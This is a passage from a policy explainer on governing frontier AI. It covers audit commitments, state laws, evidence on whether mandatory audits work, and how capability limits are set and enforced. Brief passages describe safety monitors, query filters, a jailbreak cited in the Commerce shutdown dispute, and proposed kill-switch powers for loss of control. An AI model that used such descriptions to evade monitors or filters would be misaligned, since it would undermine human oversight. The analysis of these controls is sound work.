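- An independent outside auditor or assessor evaluates how well they work.
- An independent committee of the board oversees the process and makes sure that the company fixes every problem found.

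Companies are also to monitor their models' abilities in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and to meet regularly to develop shared standards. The auditor would therefore examine the company's controls, much as in Illinois, and a good result would not certify that any model was safe. The Illinois Act has no direct equivalent to the fourth layer. It requires the developer to publish the auditor's findings, but it does not require a board committee to ensure that someone acts on them.

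The Accord originally had no deadlines, but the companies accepted some after meeting with the administration's AI task force in early December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists them. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls in place and "aim to" convene an independent board committee to review compliance.

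Oddly, the auditor arrives a month before the standards. An experienced auditor could use that month to point out gaps in a draft, but if it helps write the standards, it will later be judging its own work. If it waits, it has little to audit against. Stan also reports that the auditors have no deadline for finishing, so a company could meet the December deadline with a signed contract and no audit.

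The Accord also sets no penalties, names no enforcer and does not require companies to publish the auditors' findings. Anthropic was already using METR, SecureBio and Accenture as evaluators before it accepted the deadline, and might meet it by extending one of those contracts.

### Support and criticism

Trump called the Accord "morally binding". The vice president presented it as an example of working with AI companies instead of regulating them, according to *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026). Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, stressed the public's need for confidence that the technology works as intended. Secret audits are a poor way to provide that confidence, because if a company publishes only the good results, readers will learn to discount them.

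Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, gives the Accord more qualified support. Londono considers it a positive step in many ways because it moves towards an industry standard without a new regulator, but thinks it leaves questions about governing frontier AI unanswered. The best argument for the Accord is probably its speed. It could put auditors inside six companies a year before Illinois requires any, and legislators would learn from the auditors' early mistakes which rules to write.

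A coalition had asked for mandatory audits in a letter of 16 September, less than two weeks before the signing. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) sums up the terms for the companies as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and policing themselves.

Some of the criticism comes from technology auditors. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who will audit the AI auditors and calls the gap a giant loophole. In Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), another auditor argues that the Accord needs rules for the profession, partly because careless firms will otherwise undercut careful ones. Both have a commercial interest, since Desai's firm sells accredited AI assurance and strict entry rules tend to favour established firms. But the Gujarat trial supports their main point. With nobody checking the work, auditors there undercut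 one another, and plants typically paid far less than a proper audit cost.

The Accord may be enforceable to a small extent. From January 2027, Illinois will prohibit frontier developers from misleading the public about how they manage catastrophic risk. A signatory that claimed to have passed an audit it had failed could be fined there, but one that hired no auditor and said nothing about it probably would not be.

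### Whether the state laws will last

When Pritzker signed the Illinois law, he said Congress and the president should pass similar legislation, the Daily Herald reported. The White House has instead been trying to curb state laws. In December 2025, Trump signed the *Executive Order on Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, which directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order cannot repeal a state statute, so the Illinois audits will go ahead unless a court or Congress stops them. A later national plan, the *White House National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026), was still only a proposal in July 2026.

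The Illinois Act lets a developer comply by following a federal law, regulation or guidance document that the state agency has designated as equivalent. To qualify, the federal document must require independent audits at least as strict as those in Illinois and have comparable rules on reporting incidents. The Accord almost certainly does not qualify, because it requires nothing. Open Magazine reported in the autumn that the federal government was considering giving it legal force. A binding version with real audits could spare companies duplicate reviews, but a weak federal law that overrode state laws would end the only compulsory audits of frontier developers in the country.

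| Regime | What outsiders must check | What the public gets | Who enforces it | Maximum penalty | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Compliance with the Act's safety rules and the developer's own framework, every year | A summary and a redacted audit report | State Attorney General | $1 million, then $3 million per violation | Audits from January 2028 |
| California SB 53 | Nothing | The framework and reports on new models | State Attorney General | $1 million per violation | January 2026 |
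| New York RAISE Act | Nothing | The framework and reports on new models | State Attorney General | $1 million, then $3 million per violation | January 2027 |
| EU Code of Practice | Models with systemic risk, with two exemptions | Summaries in some cases | European Commission, through the AI Act | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | August 2025; fines from August 2026 |
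| White House Accord | The company's own safety controls | Nothing required | Nobody | None | Auditors hired by 31 December 2026 |

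## Do mandatory audits change what companies do?

Mandatory audits can change what companies do, but the evidence is strongest where an authority also checks the auditors' work. In the US, companies whose auditors face government inspection seem to produce more reliable financial accounts. New York City required employers to audit their hiring software but barely enforced the rule, and researchers who looked for the audits found few. There is no such evidence yet for frontier AI developers, because their first mandatory audits, in Illinois, start in 2028.

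### Hiring software in New York City

New York City's Local Law 144, which took effect in July 2023, bars employers from using certain automated hiring tools unless an independent auditor has tested the tool for racial and gender bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the audit and tell applicants about the tool. *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024) describes the law as the first in the world to require bias audits of commercial algorithms.

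The auditor mainly reports the impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by that of the group with the highest rate. If 100 men and 100 women apply and the tool advances 50 of the men and 40 of the women, the women's impact ratio is 0.4 / 0.5, or 0.8. As a rule of thumb, US regulators look more closely for discrimination when the ratio is below 0.8. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so an employer could publish a ratio of 0.3 and keep using the tool, although someone could sue under another law.

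In autumn 2023, Wright and colleagues had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers as if looking for jobs, for up to 30 minutes each. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York, 14 (about 5%) had published an audit.

The other 95% of employers had not necessarily broken the law. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Two employers could therefore run identical software and only one would need an audit. Employers judge for themselves whether the law covers their use of a tool, and of the 26 that answered the researchers' questions, 23 said it did not apply to them. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", because an outsider who finds no audit can't tell whether the employer is breaking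 the law or is outside it.

Employers also have a financial reason not to publish audit results. The fine is at most $1,500 a day per violation, or $547,500 a year, and a published ratio below 0.8 could help an applicant win a discrimination case worth far more. In interviews for a companion study, auditors said that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. The survey did find one clear change in behaviour, at a company that used such tools elsewhere but said it avoided them for jobs in New York.

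For *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues spent hundreds of hours searching for audits up to November 2024. They found 116, which covered about 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest US companies by revenue. Just over half of the audits contained at least one ratio below 0.8, so some employers publish unflattering results. Only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023 were followed by another in 2024. Some of the other employers may have stopped using the tool, but others probably skipped the yearly audit.

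Many of these audits reveal little about bias. In 83% of them, the auditor did not know the race or sex of some applicants. Suppose that in the example above, another 20 applicants had not stated their sex. If all 20 were women whom the tool rejected, the women's selection rate would be 40 out of 120 and their impact ratio would fall to 0.67. If all 20 were women whom it advanced, the ratio would rise to 1. Gerchick and colleagues did this calculation for the published audits and found that 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. That is an extreme case, since the applicants with missing data are unlikely to all belong to one group. If they had the same mix of race and sex as the other applicants, the figure would be 28%.

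Some auditors tested tools on invented data, which the rules allow when real data is scarce. In at least one case the invented scores came from a random number generator, so the audit could not show how the tool treats real applicants. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the law leaves the auditor, or some future standards body, to work out how to access the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. Access is especially difficult because most employers rent their software, and usually neither they nor their auditors can see how the vendor built it.

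New York City did little to catch bad or missing audits. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, examined the first two years of enforcement and called it "ineffective". Three-quarters of the Comptroller's test calls to the city's hotline never reached the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law. The department had reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 possible violations in the same audits.

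*NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, a blog post by Timko and Schmidt for a firm that sells these audits, reports that the hotline told one test caller to take the complaint to the employer that had supposedly broken the law. According to the post, the department accepted 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full but declined to create a process for finding violators without a complaint, citing limited resources and saying it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance. This is a weak defence, because applicants rarely know whether a tool has scored them and so have little basis for a complaint.

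Enforcement may now get tougher. The department has a new commissioner, more money and more staff. *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a warning to clients from the law firm WilmerHale, lists algorithmic decision-making among the commissioner's early priorities.

### Large online platforms in Europe

The European Union's Digital Services Act requires the largest online platforms and search engines, with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU, to pay for an independent audit every year. *Beyond Self-Reporting* (Zornetta, 2026) explains that platforms already published figures about themselves, but outsiders often doubted that the figures were accurate or complete.

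Under the EU's Digital Services Act, an auditor must give a platform an opinion of "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative". For either of the last two, the auditor must also recommend specific fixes and a timetable (the clause is reproduced in *Auditing Recommender Systems*, 2023). The platform must then publish the audit and its own account of what it did in response. The European Commission can fine a platform up to 6% of its worldwide turnover for breaking the Act, so platforms risk much larger penalties than New York's employers do.

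Auditors have been willing to fail platforms. Compact's *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act* counts 19 audited platforms in 2024, and every audit except Wikipedia's included negative conclusions. In 2025, 19 platforms got a negative overall opinion, Snapchat got a positive one with comments, and only the adult site Stripchat got a fully positive one.

These overall verdicts can hide progress, because a platform can meet most of its obligations and still fail. KPMG (2026), itself one of the auditors, found that negative opinions fell from 11% to 6% between the first and second years, while positive opinions rose from 72% to 79%.

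Platforms may have fixed what the auditors criticised, as the Act intends. Google, for example, published a report on the measures it took in response to its second audit. But there is no comparison group of unaudited platforms, and the share of negative opinions would also fall if auditors became more lenient or platforms replaced strict auditors.

After the first year of audits, X replaced a strict auditor, FTI Consulting, with BDO, while the other platforms kept their auditors. FTI had given X negative opinions on matters that the Commission was investigating at the time, including how X managed risks to society. EY, Deloitte and KPMG, which carried out most of the first audits, were trying to establish a norm against giving such opinions, according to the DSA Observatory's *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (2025). X may have had other reasons for the change, but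 other auditors could conclude that a harsh report might lose them a client.

The large firms' caution also makes the audits less useful to the Commission, which is supposed to use them to supervise platforms. The matters under investigation are likely to be the most serious, and an auditor who waits for the Commission's verdict on them contributes nothing to it. The Commission's first fine under the Act, €120 million against X in December 2025, came from an investigation it opened before any auditor had reported.

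*Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026) compared the first audits of YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok on a few rules about algorithms, such as the ban on showing minors adverts based on profiling. The auditors' methods were inconsistent and often lacked technical depth. They followed a general assurance standard derived from financial auditing, under which auditors mostly inspect documents, question managers and observe procedures at a particular moment. These methods work much better for a ledger, which changes only when someone edits it, than for an algorithm that responds differently to every user.

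Platforms' own explanations can be wrong as well. Solarova and colleagues cite research on TikTok accounts that had never posted a comment. For 34% of the videos it showed these accounts, TikTok gave the explanation "You commented on similar videos". An auditor who checked only that TikTok provides explanations would have passed the platform. Solarova and colleagues want auditors to create simulated users, including minors, and record what the platform shows them.

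Auditors can disagree even about a simple rule. Platforms must give users a way to declare that a post is advertising. In *DSA Audits*, the DSA Observatory compared eight platforms popular with influencers. It found that all eight had passed this part of the audit, although their auditors interpreted the rule differently and some tested it more rigorously than others.

### The inspectors of US financial auditors

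The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which Congress created in 2002 after Enron's collapse, inspects the firms that audit companies listed in the US. It visits the biggest audit firms every year and the others at least once every three years. The PCAOB's *Guided by a Mission* describes how inspectors select particular audits, concentrating on the riskiest. They then check whether the auditor did enough work to justify its opinion. The board can fine a firm or ban it from auditing listed companies. It keeps its criticisms of a firm's quality controls private for a year and publishes them only if the firm has failed to fix the problems.

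The board can inspect every American firm that audits listed companies, so researchers cannot easily compare inspected American auditors with uninspected ones. Lamoreaux's *Does PCAOB inspection access improve audit quality?* (2016) instead studies foreign companies listed in the US. All of them had to satisfy American rules, but the board could not inspect some of their auditors because the governments of those auditors' countries refused to let American inspectors in.

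Auditors open to inspection were more likely than those who were not to warn that a client might go out of business, and they reported more serious weaknesses in clients' financial controls. Their clients also did less "earnings management" (using accounting choices to make profits look better). This last result is the most relevant here because it concerns the companies' own conduct. Lamoreaux found no observable difference between the two groups of auditors before inspections began, which makes it less likely that the later gap just reflects differences between countries. But the study was not a randomised trial, and governments that kept inspectors out may have differed in other ways that began to matter later.

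*Do PCAOB Inspections Improve the Quality of Internal Control Audits?* gives some evidence that inspections make auditors more accurate, not just more likely to issue warnings out of fear of inspectors. When inspectors found more faults in an audit firm's audits of clients' financial controls, the firm went on to fail more clients, including more of those whose accounts contained errors at the time. The firm also charged higher fees, probably because it was doing more work.

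The pressure seems to come more from inspectors than from the market. In interviews the same study cites, auditors said their clients had little interest in the details of inspection reports. In the PCAOB's *The State of Audit Quality*, the board's inspections chief said auditors often told the board they feared an inspection.

This fear depends on not knowing which audits the inspectors will choose. In 2017, KPMG and the board dismissed staff over a leak of confidential inspection plans that helped KPMG's auditors prepare (Compliance Week, *All PCAOB articles*). Some of those involved had moved from the board to KPMG. The Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial regulator that oversees the board, fined KPMG $50 million in 2019. Similar leaks could happen in AI, where auditors and their future inspectors would come from the same few organisations.

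Inspection is also politically vulnerable. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have abolished the board and given its duties to the Securities and Exchange Commission. The Senate dropped the provision after the official who interprets its rules found that it did not belong in a budget bill. A body that checks AI auditors could face the same threat, especially in years when nothing has gone wrong.

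### Boeing's in-house certifiers

Aviation regulators have gone furthest in letting a company check itself on the government's behalf. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must certify that a new aircraft is safe, but it has never had enough engineers to examine every part, so it authorises some of the manufacturer's employees to approve much of the work for it. Boeing paid and managed the employees who were supposed to represent the FAA's interests when they reviewed their colleagues' designs.

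The FAA certified the 737 MAX in 2017. The aircraft had new software called MCAS, which could push the nose down automatically and relied on a single sensor at a time. Faulty sensor readings triggered MCAS on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both planes crashed, killing 346 people in total.

The House Transportation Committee's final report of September 2020 found that Boeing had evidence of the danger years earlier. In a 2012 simulator session, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when the software activated unexpectedly, and described the result as "catastrophic". At least four of the Boeing employees authorised to act for the FAA knew about this, and none of them told the agency. In a 2016 Boeing survey that the committee obtained, 39% of the authorised employees who responded said they had perceived undue pressure,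 and 29% worried about what would happen if they reported it.

The Transportation Department's inspector general reached a similar conclusion in 2021. FAA engineers did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash, partly because Boeing had presented the software as a modest change to an existing system. The FAA could have refused certification, but it lacked the information that would have led it to do so.

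Delegation itself was not reckless. The FAA had relied on manufacturers' employees for decades while flying became extremely safe, and those employees often understood the aircraft better than any official could. In December 2020, Congress kept the system but required the FAA to approve the individuals whom manufacturers choose for this work, and outlawed interference with them. The Frontier Model Forum is right that internal teams at AI developers know their systems best. But Boeing's internal teams knew about the test pilot's ten-second reaction time, and the case shows how badly a review can go wrong when the people with the relevant knowledge all depend on the developer for their careers.

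### More inspections in Gujarat

A government that distrusts auditors could send more inspectors of its own. In *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues tested this with the same state regulator they worked with in the Gujarat auditor trial. They doubled the inspection rate at a randomly chosen group of factories. The regulator normally decided which plants to visit, but the researchers required it to assign the extra inspections at random.

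Compliance rose only slightly. Duflo and colleagues suspected that the extra inspections were poorly targeted, since inspectors found fewer extreme polluters on random visits than on visits the regulator chose. The auditor trial had shown that extreme polluters were the ones the regulator usually punished, so most other plants had little to fear from a visit.

Duflo and colleagues modeled how the regulator and the factories behave, using the trial's results to estimate the model, so that they could separate the effect of extra visits from the effect of choosing plants at random. They found that the regulator concentrated its own inspections on the plants it expected to be dirtiest, which might get ten visits a year, while half of all plants got fewer than one. In the model's simulations, inspections the regulator assigned cut pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones.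 This was true even though the regulator had poor information about pollution, and better monitoring would have reduced emissions further.

Random assignment helped in the auditor trial because it determined which auditor each plant got, so plants couldn't pick a lenient one. In the inspection trial, it instead determined which plants got a visit, which wasted inspectors' time on plants that were already fairly clean. A sensible AI regulator could assign auditors at random but still choose which companies to audit based on where it expects to find problems.

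### What carries over to AI developers

Audits and inspections seem to change companies' behaviour when a bad result has consequences for the company, when a careless auditor might be caught, and when it is clear what counts as a failure.

| Case | What a company risks | Who checks the checker | How clear the standard is |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York hiring tools | Up to $1,500 a day per violation, rarely if ever imposed | A city agency that found one problem where the state found 17 | A simple formula with no pass mark, and employers decide whether the law covers them |
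| EU platforms | Up to 6% of worldwide turnover | The European Commission receives the reports | Important terms undefined |
| US company accounts | Lawsuits, fines and loss of investors' trust | A dedicated inspectorate that can fine or ban auditors | Detailed accounting and auditing rules |
| Boeing 737 MAX | Refusal of certification, or grounding | The FAA, which did not fully understand the software | Detailed rules, but weak on new software in an old design |
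| Gujarat factories | Closure, mostly for extreme polluters | Usually nobody; engineering colleges during the auditor trial | Numerical pollution limits |

The Illinois law avoids some of these problems. A developer can't easily claim the law doesn't apply to it, because its revenue and the scale of its training are hard to hide, so the "null compliance" seen in New York should be rare. But the law creates no inspectorate for auditors, and the best evidence that mandatory audits improve companies' conduct comes from a system that has one.

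A body that inspected AI auditors would have a harder job than the accounting board. An inspector of financial audits can find out whether the auditor confirmed a bank balance, and the balance has a correct value. For many claims about what an AI model cannot do, an inspector might only be able to confirm that the auditor ran sensible tests.

The small number of frontier developers makes it harder to find out whether audits work. Lamoreaux compared many companies, and the Gujarat researchers randomised hundreds of factories. Nobody will be able to run a similar study on about ten developers that are all changing quickly. A fall in bad findings could mean that companies are safer or that auditors are more lenient, as it could among Europe's platforms. Repeating individual audits with a second team would be more informative than counting how many developers pass.

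Because there are fewer developers, regulators can also inspect all of them. The choice that mattered in Gujarat was where to send the inspectors. Here, auditors would have to choose within each company which model to examine, which team to interview and which of the developer's claims to doubt. An auditor who gives every part of a safety framework equal attention each year would repeat the mistake of the random visits. But auditors need some idea of where the danger is to target their work well, and developers currently know far more about that than any regulator.

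Annual audits may also be too slow. An accounting fraud often runs for years, so a yearly check has several chances to catch it before the company collapses. Developers can train, release and replace a frontier model within a year. Because Illinois sets no deadline for the audit, the first public account of how a company handled a model could appear after customers have moved on to the next one.

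## How are limits on AI capabilities set and enforced?

Developers set most of the limits on frontier models themselves. The European Commission has the clearest legal power to take a model off the market, but there is no public sign that it has done so. No US statute lets the government block a model for being too capable, but in June 2026 the Commerce Department's use of export controls took two of Anthropic's models offline worldwide. Bills in Congress would create a dedicated power to block models, but none has become law.

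Any limit needs a trigger, someone to decide when it applies, a way to notice breaches, and a consequence.

| Limit | Trigger | Who decides | How a breach comes to light | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's safety framework | Test results that suggest a dangerous ability | OpenAI's leaders, with its board committee above them | Mostly through staff or auditors | Up to $1 million per violation in California |
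| Anthropic's restriction of Mythos | Anthropic's view of the model's hacking ability | Anthropic | Anthropic monitors use | Anthropic can cut off the customer |
| US export-control letter | A risk that foreign military intelligence gets the technology | US Commerce Department | Investigations and company disclosures | Fines or prison |
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ training operations, or a Commission decision | European Commission | Company notices, incident reports and tests | Withdrawal or recall; fines of up to 3% of turnover |
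| US chip export controls | A chip's performance and destination | US Commerce Department | Customs checks and investigations | Fines or prison |

### From a test result to a safeguard

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework shows how a capability threshold works. The April 2025 version covers biology and chemistry, hacking, and AI that improves itself. A model reaches the "High" level in biology if, compared with the tools available in 2021, it could meaningfully help a novice with some technical background create a known biological or chemical threat.

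Nobody can directly test whether a model would help a novice make a pathogen, because the experiment would mean teaching novices to do it. OpenAI instead tests the model on related tasks, such as working out why a laboratory procedure failed. A high score doesn't prove that the model would help a real novice, and the model may score low only because the testers prompted it poorly.

OpenAI staff write up the results, and an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends whether to treat the model as High. If the model is treated as High, staff write a second report on the safeguards, and the group judges whether they reduce the risk of severe harm enough for release. OpenAI's leaders then decide whether to release the model, but the board's safety committee can halt the release.

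In July 2025 OpenAI took this approach with ChatGPT agent, a model that could browse the web and operate a computer. The company said it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe biological harm, but treated it as High as a precaution. OpenAI trained the model to refuse dangerous requests and added a two-stage monitor. A fast program flagged conversations about biology, and a slower reasoning model then judged whether the answer was dangerous. OpenAI could also ban the user.

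OpenAI acted because it could no longer rule out the danger. That is a sensible response to an ambiguous test, but a company in a hurry could see the same scores and wait for firmer evidence. If OpenAI skipped the safeguards, its own staff would probably be the first to notice. California can fine large developers for breaking their own published frameworks. This gives their commitments some legal force, but developers set their own thresholds and can change them. It is also unclear whether developers will keep to their thresholds under pressure.

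### Giving a model to a chosen few

A developer can also decide that a model is safe for some users but not others. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and gave it only to selected organisations, in a programme called Project Glasswing. The company's reason was that the model was so good at finding security flaws that the software industry needed time to prepare (Willison, 2026, *Anthropic's Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*). It had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser.

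The first partners given access to Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview included Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, according to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI. Engadget's *Anthropic expands its Claude Mythos preview to more partners* reports that the original group had nearly 50 members and that Anthropic later invited about 150 more. Early access was meant to let defenders repair their software before attackers had a comparable model. This works only if the repairs reach users, and every added partner is another organisation whose login details someone might steal.

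On 9 June Anthropic launched a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, for general use. Automated filters check users' queries and send those on certain topics, including cybersecurity, to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic said the filters triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. It also launched Mythos 5 for a small group of defenders and infrastructure providers. Mythos 5 is the same underlying model as Fable 5 with some of the safeguards lifted, so the two products differ only in their filters and in who can use them.

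Even when filters like these work well, most of the sessions they reroute are harmless. Suppose users start a million sessions a day, 100 of them malicious, and the filters reroute 50,000, including every malicious one. Then 49,900 of the rerouted sessions, or 99.8%, are harmless. A narrower filter would annoy fewer customers but might miss some of the malicious sessions.

Anthropic chose the broad version of Fable 5's biology safeguards so that it could release the model sooner. In its account of the safeguards, Anthropic explains that the alternative was to hold the model back until its researchers had built a more precise filter. This seems a reasonable trade for most users, but less so for a biologist who paid for Fable 5 and is repeatedly given a weaker model instead.

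Anthropic also keeps Fable customers' data for 30 days to look for successful jailbreaks and shut them down. No outside body set the terms of this restriction, and Anthropic could have dropped it at any time.

### The order that switched off Fable and Mythos

On 12 June, three days after the launch, Anthropic received a Commerce Department letter that required a licence before any foreign national could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5, even inside the US. The requirement also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality at short notice, so it disabled both models for everyone within hours.

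The legal instrument was an "is-informed" letter, a private notice that a company needs a licence for particular exports. The department had used such letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular customers in China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*, but it had never used one to cover every foreigner in the world.

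The letter's legal basis looks doubtful. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the letter treats letting someone use a model over the internet as an export. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department said that remote access to software was not an export if no technology or source code was transferred. A bill before Congress would give the department power over remote access, which suggests that some legislators think it lacks that power now. A customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the letter, but the government has since withdrawn the letter, so the courts may never decide the question.

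Anthropic and the government also disagreed about the danger. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic said the government appeared to be reacting to a narrow jailbreak, which amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. It said other public models could find the same flaws without a jailbreak. Anthropic had a commercial reason to play the problem down, and the government did not publish its evidence, so outsiders can't tell who was right.

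On 26 June the department let certain trusted partners use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls entirely. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick cited a new assessment of the risk of the technology falling into the wrong hands, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Fable 5 returned with an extra filter, and Anthropic acknowledged that the filter flagged harmless requests more often during routine coding.

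The episode shows that a government can stop a model very quickly if a company runs it on servers it controls. But the order was poorly targeted as a limit on a dangerous capability, because its terms would have let an American criminal keep using Fable 5 and Anthropic's American staff keep using Mythos 5 internally. It became a general shutdown only because checking people's nationality was difficult in practice.

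Five Democratic senators complained about the process in a letter of 4 August, reproduced in *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, 2026). They asked what standard the administration applies, how a company can rebut the evidence, and what legal authority supported any changes officials had demanded to a model. They also warned that customers who fear sudden shutdowns will turn to Chinese models. As evidence, they cited a Chinese lab whose share price roughly doubled after the suspension, though the rise may have had other causes.

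Anthropic says it supports giving the government power to block unsafe deployments through a transparent legal process. There was little sign of such a process by autumn. Gold (2026) reports in *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework* that the voluntary testing framework President Trump ordered in June was still secret in October.

### What the European Commission can order

The EU's AI Act, which has no US equivalent, requires a developer to notify the European Commission within two weeks after its model reaches 10²⁵ training operations, or after learning that it will. The developer can argue that the model poses no systemic risk despite passing this threshold. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, for instance after a warning from the Act's panel of independent scientists.

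Developers of these models must test them, reduce the risks, protect them against theft and report serious incidents. The Commission, acting through its AI Office, enforces these duties in stages:

- It can demand documents and information.
- If those don't settle the matter, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, with access that may extend to source code.
- If an evaluation raises a serious and well-founded concern about systemic risk, it can require the developer to reduce the risk.
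- It can also require the developer to restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it.

A developer that refuses access, gives false information or ignores a required measure risks a turnover-based fine under the Act. It can challenge the fine at the EU's Court of Justice.

The developers' duties have applied since August 2025, and the Commission's enforcement powers since 2 August 2026. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission is not publicly known to have restricted, withdrawn or recalled a model under the Act, or to have fined a model's developer. It may have sent requests for information, which can stay private. It got access to Mythos through an agreement with Anthropic, two months before its enforcement powers took effect.

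These powers address much of what the senators complained about, since the Act sets out a trigger, a sequence of steps and a right of appeal. But they are slow. A dispute over documents, followed by an evaluation, could easily last longer than the 18 days between the US government imposing its restrictions and lifting them. And the Commission can only take a model off the European market, so a developer could obey by blocking European customers while carrying on everywhere else.

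### Proposals in the US Congress

Members of Congress have proposed at least seven ways to oversee or stop frontier models.

| Proposal | Main power | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Warner's AI Safety Board | Enforceable standards, and access to models 45 days before release | Blocked in the Senate, 29 September 2026 |
| Warner's Secure AI Act | National Security Agency access 21 days before release | Introduced |
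| Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act | An emergency "kill switch" | Blocked in the Senate, September 2026 |
| Lieu and Moran's AI Kill Switch Act | Homeland Security could order a slowdown or shutdown | Introduced in the House, July 2026 |
| Trahan and Obernolte's FRONTIER Act | Public reports on models, and incident reports to the government | Proposed in the House, July 2026 |
| Cruz, Klobuchar and Thune's draft | The government could block unsafe releases | Talks stalled, September 2026 |
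| Sanders and Casar's ban | A permanent ban on superintelligence | Introduced, September 2026 |

Senator Mark Warner's main bill would create an AI Safety Board inside the Commerce Department. Frontier developers would have to write safety plans and report incidents within 30 days, or within 72 hours if national security was at immediate risk, according to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026). The board would have 45 days to examine a model and could enforce technical standards, but Roll Call's account mentions no power to veto a release. Warner's other bill is weaker. According to King & Spalding, it would let the National Security Agency examine a model but would not require government approval or make the developer fix any problems it found.

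Warner asked the Senate to pass the board bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that fails if any senator objects. Ted Cruz, who chairs the Commerce Committee, objected that the bill gave the board and the department too much authority, and said he would prefer a role for "independent judges". Belmore (2026), in *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*, reports that Warner does not intend to drop the bill.

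Senator John Kennedy's bill failed in the same way two weeks earlier, as The Express Tribune's *US Senate blocks AI 'kill switch' bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026) reported. Rand Paul objected to it, according to Bolt's opinion piece *Rand Paul Blocks John Kennedy's AI 'Kill Switch' Bill* (2026), which takes Paul's side. The Senate never voted on either bill, so the defeats don't show how many senators would support them.

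The AI Kill Switch Act, which Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced in the House, is separate from Kennedy's bill. It would require developers to keep the ability to slow down or shut off their most powerful systems. According to TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI*, the secretary of homeland security could order a slowdown or shutdown after a loss of control, or after a model's unintended conduct caused at least 10 deaths or $100 million in damage. Most of this power is corrective, since it applies after people have died or lost money.

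The penalty in the House bill is far heavier than those in state law. Tom's Hardware's *Kill switches for most powerful AI models proposed by Bipartisan bill* puts it at up to $20 million for each day a company defies an order. A developer with $10 billion in annual revenue takes in about $27 million a day, so the maximum fine would take nearly three-quarters of its revenue for each day of defiance and would be hard to treat as a cost of doing business.

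A draft by Cruz, the Democrat Amy Klobuchar and the Republican leader John Thune contained the most direct power to stop a release. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relays a Reuters report that the government could block certain models it judged unsafe, and that the company could challenge the decision in federal court. A later Reuters story, carried in Deccan Chronicle as *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026), describes a milder version, in which the commerce secretary could ask developers to prove that they were taking reasonable precautions. The negotiators had published no text, so both reports rely on people close to the talks. The talks had stalled by 29 September, according to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026).

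A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would permanently ban artificial superintelligence and create a cabinet-level department to police the industry (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*). It would also outlaw systems with certain "precursor" traits and pause advanced AI development. Any ban on superintelligence has to cover precursors of some kind, because a regulator that waited for the finished system would act too late. But the choice of traits determines which systems are banned, and an article in *Reason* magazine argued that the bill would criminalise AI that already exists. Casar has since called a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, a priority for the next Congress.

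### Florida's request to a court

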